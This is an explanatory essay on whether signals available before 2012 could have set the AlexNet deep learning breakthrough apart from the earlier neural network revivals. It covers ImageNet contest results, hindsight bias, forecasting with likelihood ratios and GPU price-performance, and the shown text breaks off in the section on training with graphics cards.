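# Which signals before 2012 separated the deep learning breakthrough from earlier false dawns?

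## What happened in 2012, and what had the earlier revivals achieved?

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which computers learn from examples using neural networks with many layers. It is now the usual way to make computers recognise images, transcribe speech or produce text. Image recognition researchers adopted it quite suddenly. In September 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the yearly ImageNet image recognition contest and beat the next-best team by about ten percentage points. Within two years, almost every team in the contest was using the same kind of network.

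Neural networks were an old idea by 2012. Researchers had taken them up enthusiastically in the late 1980s and again, in a more practical spirit, in the 1990s, and both times most of the field moved on to other methods. Both episodes were false dawns in that interest and results surged, but neural networks did not become the main method within a few years. The question is whether a careful observer could have known, from evidence available before the 2012 result, that this time would be different.

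### How the competing methods work

A neural network is a large mathematical function made up of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function (often max(0, x), which turns negative sums into zero). The units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In image recognition, the first layer receives the pixel values and the last layer gives a score for each possible label. The weights start out random. Training runs batches of labelled examples through the network and, after each batch, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right answers more probable.

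Finding that direction is easy for weights in the last layer but hard for weights deep inside the network, because changing those alters everything downstream. Backpropagation, the standard solution, starts at the output, where the error is known, and computes how much the error would change with each weight in the final layer. It then uses the chain rule of calculus to compute the same quantities for the layer before, and so on back to the first layer. One backward sweep gives a correction for every weight. The corrections are tiny, so training repeats the whole cycle thousands or millions of times.

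A network in which every unit has its own weight for every pixel is a very wasteful way to process images. The Toronto network, later known as AlexNet, took in images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, so a single fully connected unit in its first layer would have needed 150,528 weights. A convolutional network learns small filters and applies each one at regular steps across the whole image, so a filter that responds to a slanted edge, for example, will respond to it anywhere. AlexNet's first layer had 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, with 363 weights each. Later layers apply further filters to the outputs of earlier ones, and pooling steps in between keep only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, which makes exact position matter less. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012, reprinted in 2017 with a new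 prologue) argues that this design builds in mostly correct assumptions about images, and so saves a great many weights with little loss of accuracy.

The best image-recognition systems before 2012 worked quite differently. People, not training, decided what a system should measure in an image. The University of Oxford's entry in the 2012 contest, which the team describes on ImageNet's official results page, is a fair specimen:

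- The team took small patches from all over the image, at several scales, and summarised each one with SIFT, a hand-designed recipe that records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction. A second summary recorded colour.
- They fitted a statistical model with 1,024 components to the patches, which served as a sort of catalogue of typical patches, and then described each image by how its own patches departed from the catalogue. This gave two lists of about 135,000 numbers each, known as Fisher vectors.
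- Only at this point did the labels come in. For each of the 1,000 categories the team trained a support vector machine to tell images of that category from all the others.

A support vector machine treats each image as a point in a space with one dimension for each number describing the image. If some points are leopards and the rest are not, many flat boundaries might separate the two groups, and the method picks the one with the widest empty margin on either side. Where the groups overlap, it balances a wider margin against fewer mistakes. Its appeal was partly mathematical, because its training problem has a single best value that a computer can reliably reach, while a neural network can end up with different solutions depending on its random starting weights. But a linear support vector machine of this kind has to take its features as given, so if SIFT discards something that distinguishes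 a leopard from a jaguar, training on labels can't recover it.

### The 2012 contest

ImageNet itself is a dataset. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton and later Stanford, led the group that collected it from the web and paid crowd workers to check the labels. The contest, which started in 2010, used a slice of it: about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Teams trained their systems on these, ran them on test images and submitted five guesses for each one. The top-5 error is the share of test images for which none of the five guesses is right. (The allowance of five is there because a photograph often shows several things, while the contest gives it only one label.)

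The scores below come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' history of the competition. All are for systems that used only the supplied training images.

| Year | Winning team | Main method | Winner's top-5 error | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and university partners | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 28.2% | 33.6% |
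| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe and a partner | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto ("SuperVision") | Convolutional network (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| 2014 | Google ("GoogLeNet") | Convolutional network | 6.7% | 7.3% |

The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011 and by 9.4 points the year after. The organisers changed some of the categories in 2011 and again in 2012, so comparisons across those years are slightly loose. But the changes don't explain the drop. Krizhevsky and his co-authors also ran AlexNet on the 2010 test images, where its error was 17.0%, against 28.2% for that year's winner and 25.7% for the best result published in the meantime. Luck in the draw of test images doesn't explain the drop either, since Russakovsky and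 colleagues put the 99.9% confidence interval for AlexNet's error at 16.0% to 16.8%, and the runner-up's at 25.7% to 26.7%.

AlexNet had eight layers with learned weights, five convolutional and three fully connected, and 60 million adjustable parameters. It worked directly on pixel values, without SIFT or Fisher vectors. The team trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics processing units (GPUs) made for video games, because the network was too big for the three gigabytes of memory on one. About 90 passes through the training images took five to six days.

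The network had 60 million parameters and only 1.2 million training images, so it risked memorising its training set. To reduce this risk, the team cut random 224-pixel squares out of slightly larger images, flipped them left to right and shifted their colours, so that the network rarely trained on exactly the same picture twice. They also used dropout, then a new technique, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step so that no unit can rely on particular others. They replaced the smooth S-shaped functions used in most earlier networks with max(0, x), a change that on its own made training six times faster in a test on a smaller network. Depth also mattered. When Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle layers, the share of images for which the network's first guess was right fell by about two percentage points, even though each convolutional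 layer held no more than 1% of the parameters.

AlexNet's error rate is correctly reported as both 16.4% and 15.3%, because the team submitted two versions to the contest. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five such networks lowered it to 16.4%. The second version reached 15.3% by adding two more networks to the average. The team had first trained those two on the entire ImageNet release of autumn 2011, about 15 million labelled images in 22,000 categories, and then adjusted them to the contest's 1,000 categories.

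The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, used only the supplied images. The like-for-like comparison is therefore between error rates of 16.4% for AlexNet and 26.2% for ISI, although the AlexNet paper's abstract compares ISI's rate with the 15.3% AlexNet achieved using extra images. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), their joint Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton write that the network almost halved the error rate. This is a little generous, since the cut was 37% on the supplied data and 41% with the extra images.

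The other five teams in the 2012 classification task all used hand-designed features, and their best error rates ranged from 26.2% to 34.5%. AlexNet also won the contest's second task, which required systems to draw a box around the object as well as name it, with an error rate of 34.2% compared with Oxford's 50.0%.

### The shift that followed

The next year's entries made 2012 a turning point, which a single win, even a large one, would not have done. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years together, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that the "vast majority" of entries used deep convolutional networks. In 2014, when 36 teams entered, "almost all" did. They give no exact count, but the scores are consistent with their description. Of the 18 teams with a classification result in 2013, 16 beat the 2012 runner-up, and nine beat AlexNet's 16.4% error rate. Other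 groups could evidently reproduce the result and improve on it within a year, which suggests that it did not depend on some peculiar skill in Toronto.

The switch took slightly longer in object detection, where a system has to find every object of certain kinds in a picture. The 2013 winner still relied on hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to rescore the results. By 2014 the top teams in all the contest's tasks relied heavily on such networks.

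The error kept falling after that. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, lists winning errors of 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human. The organisers then retired the classification task. Today's leading AI systems, including the chatbots, are also neural networks, mostly of a later design called the transformer.

### Earlier rises and falls

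The first wave of enthusiasm came in the late 1950s, when Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron, a machine with a 400-pixel camera and a single layer of 512 adjustable weights that learned to sort simple images. It faded after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in their book *Perceptrons* how little a network with one layer of weights could do.

More layers would remove that limit, but researchers needed a practical way to train them. Interest began to return in the early 1980s. The physicist John Hopfield published an influential network model in 1982, and in 1985 Hinton and two colleagues described a network that could learn more than one layer of weights, though slowly. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams set off the boom with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, published in *Nature*. Others had worked out the basic idea of back-propagation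 in the 1970s, but this paper made it popular.

The next revival came in the late 1980s. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, write that researchers demonstrated many applications in these years, and that the hardware, software and data of the time were enough to train two layers of weights. In theory two layers can represent practically any function, so this limit did not seem serious. This revival was separate from the larger boom in expert systems, programs made of hand-written rules, which collapsed at about the same time. In their 2017 prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues concede that backpropagation in the 1980s "did not live up to the very high expectations of its advocates". Hinton, a co-author, had been one of the chief advocates, which makes the admission more credible. Networks with many layers, which should have given the most impressive results,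 proved very hard to train.

The 1990s revival, roughly 1992 to 1996, generated less excitement but produced more working systems. At Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits, at first on ZIP codes from the US Postal Service. After successful field trials, the technology went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, the historian Thomas Haigh writes in the *Communications of the ACM* column *Between the Booms* (2024). At one point it read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. In speech recognition, a few groups with special hardware built neural networks that competed with the best existing systems.

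The 1990s revival was a false dawn only in the narrow sense, because its products worked and made money. The networks inside them also closely resembled AlexNet. The document reader that LeCun's group described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, compared with AlexNet's eight layers and 60 million parameters.

People in the mid-1990s could easily have thought they were seeing the start of something. In 1994 Haigh, then a student at Manchester, interviewed the professor who ran the university's AI group. The professor thought that AI had perhaps three "islands of success" and named neural networks as the latest. A year later Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which became the standard one, gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters.

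Alspector and Dietterich write that during the 1990s researchers showed that support vector machines and other statistical methods had properties similar to those of neural networks but rested on better theory, and that these methods then dominated machine learning until deep learning overtook them. Attempts to extend neural networks from digits to larger, more complicated images went badly. In the autumn of 2008, a Princeton computer science student who later wrote the Understanding AI article left a lecture on neural networks with the impression that they were a backwater, while Li's group was assembling ImageNet in the same building.

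The third rise had begun two years earlier, in 2006, when Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*. It offered a way around the difficulty of training many layers: pretraining, or training the network on unlabelled data first. In a common version that Bengio and colleagues describe, one layer learns to pick out features from which it can reconstruct its input. A second layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on upwards. Backpropagation then uses labelled examples to adjust the whole stack, starting from sensible weights instead of random ones. Hinton's circle called this work deep learning, after the many layers, and the name spread with the method.

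Pretraining did much to overcome the accepted view that deep networks were too hard to train, but AlexNet did not use it. The Toronto team started from random weights and used labelled images throughout, even for the two extra networks that contributed to the 15.3% score. Someone who had followed the field closely from 2006 to 2011 could have been right about neural networks and still have had good reason to think, wrongly, that pretraining was essential to their success.

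Most people in computer vision were not following work on neural networks closely, or were not persuaded by it. Krizhevsky and colleagues say that at about the time of AlexNet, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

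## How can a signal be tested once the outcome is known?

Anyone who knows about AlexNet can find signs in 2011 that it was coming, but they could also find encouraging signs in 1991 or 1996, when no breakthrough followed. A fact from 2011 is useful to a forecaster only if it was missing from the earlier revivals and someone who did not know the outcome could have recognised it. The second condition is hard to check afterwards, because knowing the outcome changes how people read the evidence, mostly without their noticing.

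### What hindsight does to judgment

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and four possible endings. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account plus a final sentence saying which ending had happened, and for three of those groups that sentence was false. Everyone then used the account to estimate the probability of each ending, and rated the relevance of each fact in it on a seven-point scale.

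Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with 24 announced endings in total. For every ending, students who believed it had happened gave it a higher average probability than students who had read no ending. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. For instance, students who had read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21% and 38%.

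Believing in a particular ending also seemed to change how important students found the facts in the account. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. In one version, students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78, compared with 4.28 among students who had read no ending.

Asking people to set their knowledge aside hardly helped. Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still inflated its probability by 9.2 points. Another 94 had to guess how uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and they inflated it by 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly lower than the original 10.8.

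People's memories of their own predictions are also unreliable. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth collected predictions just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked the same people what they had predicted. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they now believed had happened. A researcher who recalls in 2020 that they already expected the breakthrough in 2011 may be sincere but misremember how likely they thought it was.

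FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the experiment and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the version in which people try to ignore what they know. It had a large sample of 890 participants and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures, from 2024 and 2025, are a reason not to rely on Fischhoff's exact numbers. But guarding against hindsight takes little effort and would be worth doing even if the true effect were half as big.

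Fischhoff recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced this work. Wohlstetter wanted to explain why the United States missed the coming attack despite having so much intelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times obituary *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*, she concluded that officials could not tell the signals, such as decoded Japanese cables and ship movements, from the noise, the mass of conflicting or mistaken information that arrived with them. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote in a passage Fischhoff quotes.

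Each signal has to be read alongside the evidence that pointed the other way at the same date, because in 2011 the misleading evidence was convincing. Established methods had just won the ImageNet contest for the second year running, and most enthusiasts for deep networks credited pretraining, which turned out to be unnecessary. A list of only the facts that favoured neural networks leaves out such evidence, but nobody in 2011 knew which evidence to discard.

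### Fixing the rules first

In 2010, two years before AlexNet, a committee of the US National Research Council published two reports for the Defense Department on anticipating disruptive technologies. The glossary of the second, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2*, defines a signal loosely, as any piece of data or event relevant to spotting such a technology. One example is Apple placing a large order for touch screens. The committee set a stricter standard for a signpost, a possible future event that would indicate a coming disruption. A signpost has to be "recognizable", meaning reasonable people would agree on whether it has happened, and "actionable", meaning it matters enough to force a decision. Often it is a threshold on something measurable, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram.

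The first report, the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), includes price-performance ratios and adoption rates among its early-warning measures. It also recommends tracking venture capital, company research budgets and government grants, and counting the researchers who pursue a technology. Two of the signals tested here, computing price-performance and industry hiring and funding, are close to these measures. This is reassuring because the committee chose its measures before AlexNet, so knowledge of that result could not have influenced the choice.

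The committee also thought that technologies that had disappointed their creators could be as instructive as the successes. Its best example is the steam car, which set the land speed record in 1906 at about 127 miles an hour. Steam cars were also quieter than petrol cars, and more people knew how to service them. Petrol cars still won because of cheaper oil and mass production, so a forecaster who relied on record-breaking performance would have wrongly picked steam.

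Even the National Research Council committee slipped into hindsight when its second report called it "immediately obvious" that useful data existed before Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Wohlstetter's main argument about Pearl Harbor was that this had not been obvious at the time.

A fair test of the deep learning signals starts by defining the outcome. Here, a breakthrough means that within three years of the cut-off date, neural networks lead the main vision benchmark and become the main method in at least one other field. Requiring a second field prevents a single lucky contest result from counting as a breakthrough, and the three-year limit excludes successes that come later.

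| Case | Cut-off date | Three years end | Breakthrough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-1980s revival | 31 December 1991 | End of 1994 | No |
| 1990s revival | 31 December 1996 | End of 1999 | No |
| Deep learning | 31 December 2011 | End of 2014 | Yes |

The main cut-off dates fall at roughly the same stage of each episode: five years after the 1986 backpropagation paper, in the fifth year of the applied work of the 1990s, and five years after the 2006 pretraining paper. The 2012 case also has a cut-off of 1 September 2012, just before the contest, to show how much the last eight months added. Evidence has to date from before the cut-off, except that a later source may supply a price or a test score from the time, since knowing the outcome doesn't change what a chip cost in 2011. Later memories of what people expected don't count.

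The 1990s case is less clear-cut than the table suggests. The field had no equivalent of ImageNet, and its best-known vision test was recognizing handwritten digits. LeCun's convolutional networks were at or near the top of that test, so neural networks arguably led the main vision benchmark by 1999. The case still counts as a false dawn because they had not taken over another field.

Each signal then needs a definition that another person could apply to all three dates. "Computing became cheap enough" fails because we can tell how cheap was enough only after the success. "Computing became cheaper" fails because it has been true every year since the computer was invented. The definitions below avoid both problems.

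| Signal | Present at the cut-off date if |
|---|---|
| Computing price-performance | Over the previous five years, the computing that a dollar bought for training networks grew faster than its long-run trend |
| Dataset growth | Over the previous five years, the largest public set of labelled examples in the field grew at least tenfold |
| Wins in other fields | Neural networks had beaten the best established method on a standard test in speech or another field outside the main vision benchmark |
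| Competition results | A neural network had won an open contest that outsiders judged on hidden test data |
| Hiring and funding | Large companies were setting up or enlarging neural network groups, or funding for such work was rising sharply |
| Improvement with size | Larger networks did better on a standard test, with no levelling off at the largest size tried |

The tenfold and five-year figures are arbitrary, but anyone can check them. The entry on wins in other fields has a flaw that rewording cannot fully remove. The outcome includes neural networks taking over another field, so an early win in speech recognition is partly an early stage of the outcome itself. Such a win would be expected to have some predictive value, but it gives less advance notice than a signal from earlier in the process.

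The last step is to mark each signal as present, absent or unclear in all three cases, using the same definition each time. People tend to skip the false dawns, but these are the only source of information about false alarms. *Anticipatory Intelligence*, a page by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, lists false positive rates among the agency's measures of a forecast, along with false negatives, accuracy and lead time. With two false dawns, the observed false positive rate for a signal can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

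### Forecasters that stop at a date

Since 2025 several research groups have tried a more drastic way to remove hindsight: training a language model only on text from before a given date. The problem is much like Fischhoff's. An ordinary model asked to "forecast" the economy of 2015 was probably trained on text about what happened that year, and telling it to ignore that information may not work.

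*Fake Date Tests* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model's forecasts rely on later information. The researchers tell the model to use no information after a certain cut-off, then change only the supposed date of the forecast and the date being forecast. Because the permitted information stays the same, the forecasts should too, apart from random variation. If they shift by more than that, the model is using information from after the cut-off.

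*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) compares a model's forecasts with its recall. The model first predicts from a text whether some figure will go up or down. Separately, it is given only a name and a date and asked to recall which way the figure went, and it may answer "unknown". If the predictions are more accurate where the recall is stronger, then some of their accuracy comes from memory.

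Training a model only on text from before a cut-off date avoids the leak altogether. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) builds chat models this way and describes their accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what was predictable. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents models with yearly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

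Findings differ on how much the leak improves forecasts of share returns. *DatedGPT* reports a highly significant gain from look-ahead, while *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) reports a modest one and warns that its size depends on the model and the task.

This work comes from finance and economics, and none of it addresses the AlexNet question. The DatedGPT models could not be used to test it anyway, because even the earliest was trained on text up to the end of 2012, three months after the contest. A model trained only on text up to the end of 2011 would be worth trying. But models of this size are far weaker than the best current ones, so a poor forecast might reflect the model's limits more than the evidence. Text from before 1991 is also scarce in digital form, which would make it hard to run the same test on the false dawns.

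### How big was the jump?

A forecaster in 2011 also needed some idea of how fast progress normally was. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technological progress, measures a breakthrough by how many years of ordinary progress it delivers at once. Its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020) applies this measure to the ImageNet contest.

The method divides the improvement from 2011 to 2012 by the improvement from 2010 to 2011, which it treats as one year of normal progress. It then subtracts one for the year that had passed. The winning top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. The error fell by 2.4 percentage points in the first year and 9.4 in the second, which is 3.9 years of normal progress. AlexNet was therefore about three years ahead of the trend.

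Raw error is a questionable scale, though. As AI Impacts points out, cutting error from 50% to 49% is presumably much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. The logarithm of the error treats equal proportional cuts as equal steps. The reciprocal of the error is the number of images a system classifies per mistake, which was 3.5 in 2010, 3.9 in 2011 and 6.1 in 2012.

| Scale | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to 2012 | Years' worth of progress | Jump ahead of trend |
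|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 years |
| Logarithm of error (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 years |
| Reciprocal of error | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 years |

AlexNet was about three, four or six years ahead, depending on the scale. None of these reaches ten years, the threshold AI Impacts uses for a large discontinuity.

These numbers establish very little because the trend is based on only two points. A straight line, an exponential curve and a reciprocal curve all pass exactly through 28.2% and 25.8%. They give close predictions for the next year, between 23.4% and 23.8%, and differ seriously only further out. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". Two points also don't show how much results normally vary from year to year. The jump on the raw scale would have been 5.7 years if the 2010 winner had scored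 27.2%, and 1.8 years if it had scored 29.2%.

The calculation also assumes that the older methods would have kept improving, which they may not have. The 2012 runner-up still used them and did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, though the categories had changed a little. If those methods had stalled, AlexNet was ahead by much more than six years, and its lead can't sensibly be measured in years of normal progress.

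Nobody could have predicted the 16.4% error rate reached in the 2012 ImageNet contest by extrapolating from earlier years' results. A forecaster at the end of 2011 needed evidence from outside the contest.

### What three cases can prove

Bayes' rule describes how far such evidence should move an opinion. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. The rule is then

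new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the signal when a breakthrough is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it when none is. A signal that is equally common in both situations has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing.

Suppose a signal was present before 2012 and absent from both false dawns. The raw frequencies are one out of one and none out of two, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite. But a single success and two failures can't justify certainty. The traditional fix is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by assuming that every possible frequency is equally likely. After something has happened s times in n cases, the rule estimates the probability of its happening next time as (s + 1)/(n + 2).

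For breakthroughs this gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 2/3. For false dawns it gives (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 1/4. The likelihood ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/4, about 2.7. An observer who started at a probability of 10% (odds of 1/9) would move to odds of about 0.3, or 23%.

This is the most that any one signal can earn under the rule, and imperfect signals earn much less:

| In 2012 | In the false dawns | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
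|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent from both | 2.7 | 23% |
| Present | Present in one | 1.3 | 13% |
| Present | Present in both | 0.9 | 9% |

The slight fall in the bottom row is an artefact of having two false dawns and only one success, so it is best treated as uninformative.

The starting point of 10% is only an illustration. Starting from one in three because one of the three episodes succeeded would be a mistake, since nobody would be studying these episodes if none had. Laplace's rule is also only one possible repair. Another standard rule, due to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds half a case where Laplace's adds a whole one, which gives a ratio of 4.5 and a final probability of 33%. Counting the perceptron wave of the 1950s and 1960s as another false dawn without the signal would raise Laplace's ratio only to 3.3, and the probability to 27%. With a single success, Laplace's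 rule would need 13 false dawns, all without the signal, to reach a ratio of 10.

A likelihood ratio of 2.7 is useful. Gilman Louie, who chaired the National Research Council committee, compared a good forecast to counting cards in blackjack, which guarantees nothing in any one hand but slightly improves the odds. However, hindsight alone can produce a ratio close to that. Fischhoff expressed the effect of announcing an outcome in his first experiment as a likelihood ratio of about 2, which would raise an observer's estimate from 10% to 18% without any real evidence.

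Combining signals by multiplying their ratios does not solve the problem. Five perfect signals, each with a ratio of 2.7, multiply to about 135, which would raise odds of 1/9 to 15 to 1, or a probability of 94%. This calculation is wrong, even though someone who made it at the end of 2011 would have seemed right a year later.

Multiplying is valid only if the signals are independent within each kind of episode. Among breakthroughs, the presence of one signal must not make the others more likely, and the same must hold among false dawns. These five signals are clearly not independent. Cheap graphics chips made it practical to train larger networks, which helped the networks win contests and beat older speech recognisers, and those wins gave companies a reason to hire. Much of the list could be one development observed at several points. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*,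 a decision analysis that revisits Pearl Harbor, also discusses whether to treat signals as independent or correlated.

Treating "all five present" as a single signal shows how much the assumption of independence matters. This combined signal was present in the one success and in neither false dawn, so Laplace's rule gives it a ratio of 2.7 and the observer ends at 23%, the same as with one signal. The rise from 23% to 94% comes entirely from assuming that the five signals are independent. If they amount to two independent pieces of evidence, which seems a more reasonable guess, the observer ends at 44%.

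Searching through many possible signals makes a chance match more likely. If a fact has no bearing on neural networks and an even chance of being present in each episode, it has a one in eight chance of being present in 2012 and absent in both earlier episodes. Anyone who checked 40 such facts would expect to find about five that matched this pattern by luck.

Because the breakthrough came after the false dawns, anything that grew over those two decades can separate them perfectly. Mobile phone ownership does, but we can rule it out because nobody can explain how phones would have helped train a neural network in 2012. Three cases are too few to establish that even a serious candidate mattered, so the argument for it must rest on an explanation of how it contributed to the result.

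### Were the false dawns false?

All of these calculations depend on calling two of the episodes failures, and there is a good argument against doing so. AlexNet was largely a bigger, refined version of the network that LeCun's group described in 1998. On this view, the enthusiasts of 1991 and 1996 read the evidence correctly but lacked data and computing power.

The National Research Council reports lend this some support. The committee observed that many technologies become disruptive merely by crossing a tipping point in price or performance, without new engineering, and that a technology may exist for many years before it has its effect.

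The result depends heavily on the choice of horizon. If each episode is given 25 years instead of three, neural networks became the main method in time in every case, by 2016 for the late-1980s revival and by 2021 for the 1990s revival. That makes three successes and no failures. Laplace's rule then gives a signal present only in 2011 a probability of 2/5 among successes and, because there are no failures to count, the default 1/2 among failures. The ratio is 0.8, so a signal that perfectly separated success from failure at three years now counts slightly against success.

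Still, a 25-year horizon is too long to be a useful test. Supporters of expert systems could have asked for the same patience in the late 1980s, and 25 years later hand-written rules had not become the main method in AI. Some people who always ask for more time will turn out to be right, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. Few companies or funding agencies could have waited that long.

The three-year limit is therefore worth keeping, provided "false dawn" is not taken as a verdict on the method. Under it, a good signal has to be evidence about timing, because evidence that neural networks could work was available in all three periods. A forecaster needed to find something that had changed between 1996 and 2011. Anyone who took LeCun's cheque reader in 1996 as a sign that neural networks were about to take over would have been right about the method but nearly sixteen years early.

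## Did cheaper computing power set 2012 apart?

Computing had been getting cheaper for decades, including the years before both false dawns, so a forecaster needs a more specific signal than falling prices to set 2012 apart. Computing power did increase greatly between 1996 and 2011. Training AlexNet took less than a week on two cards made for video games, and no university could have bought anything comparable in 1996.

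"Cheap computing" can mean three things, and the answer for 2011 depends on the meaning. It can mean the rate at which operations per second per dollar grew, the level (how large a network a laboratory could afford to train), or the one-time gain researchers got by moving training from ordinary processors (CPUs) to GPUs.

### The rate was ordinary

The research group Epoch AI collected the prices and speeds of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72 years). At that rate, a dollar bought about four times as much computing at the end of 2011 as at the end of 2006.

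A fourfold gain over five years was slightly below the average for ordinary processors since 1940. The table converts several doubling times listed by Epoch AI into growth over five years.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2.46 years | 4.1 times |
| GPUs common in machine learning research | 2.07 years | 5.3 times |
| Best GPUs of each month | 2.95 years | 3.2 times |
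| CPUs since 1940 (AI Impacts) | 2.32 years | 4.5 times |
| CPUs, estimate by the economist William Nordhaus in 2001 | 1.6 years | 8.7 times |
| Moore's law, read as a doubling of speed | 2 years | 5.7 times |

The figure for GPUs used in machine learning research looks slightly better than the rest, but Epoch AI suspects this is partly because laboratories were spending more on better cards.

A trend line fitted to fifteen years could hide an early burst, but newer figures show no sign of one. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 102 GPUs that Nvidia made for data centres from 2007 on. Speed in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.67 years, while launch prices doubled every 5.03 years. Speed per dollar therefore doubled about every 2.5 years, nearly the same as in Epoch AI's result. The speeds include those of special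 circuits for neural networks, introduced from 2017, which raise the average for the whole period. So there is little reason to think progress was unusually fast before 2012, though neither study fits a separate trend to those years.

People in the field were more optimistic at the time. *Implementing Neural Networks on GPU Hardware* (Gauntt, 2010) opens with the claim that GPUs were improving two to three times as fast as CPUs. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) puts the growth of computing power per euro at 100 to 1,000 times per decade, or 10 to 32 times in five years. A forecaster who took this growth rate as the long-run trend and then looked up actual GPU prices would have concluded that progress was slowing down.

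List speeds are an incomplete measure, because a program rarely gets all the operations that a chip can deliver. In early 2011 the same Swiss group found that its training program ran two to three times faster on Nvidia's GTX 480 than on the older GTX 285, partly because a new on-chip memory made fast programs easier to write. The group's best rate of weight updates also rose, from 5 billion a second in March 2010 to 7.5 billion a year later. Growth of 50% a year would multiply the rate by about 7.6 in five years, which is better than the list prices suggest, but one group's two best figures don't establish a trend.

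The comparison with the 1990s counts more heavily against this signal, because hardware also improved fast in the late 1990s without a breakthrough. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of the best data-centre GPU in low-precision arithmetic grew by 68.7% a year between 2007 and 2025, which they describe as slightly less than the growth of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. They also note that GPU progress, unlike CPU progress in its best years, generally came with higher prices and greater power use.

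### Moving the training onto graphics cards

A GPU draws a video game by computing many pixels at the same time. Each calculation is simple, and most don't depend on one another. Neural networks involve similar work, since each unit in a layer computes its weighted sum independently of the others. CPUs of the 2000s were much better at long chains of varied instructions, which training a network hardly uses.

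In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained a two-layer network on a graphics card more than three times as fast as on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. Microsoft, which employed two of them, had already begun patenting the idea. Its application, *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, has a priority date of December 2003.

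A convolutional network takes more work to fit onto the hardware, because its filters slide across the image. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, solved this by "unrolling" the convolution. They copied the patch of image under each filter position into a row of a large table and put the filters in the columns of another. Multiplying the two tables applies every filter at every position, and CPUs and GPUs both multiply tables well.

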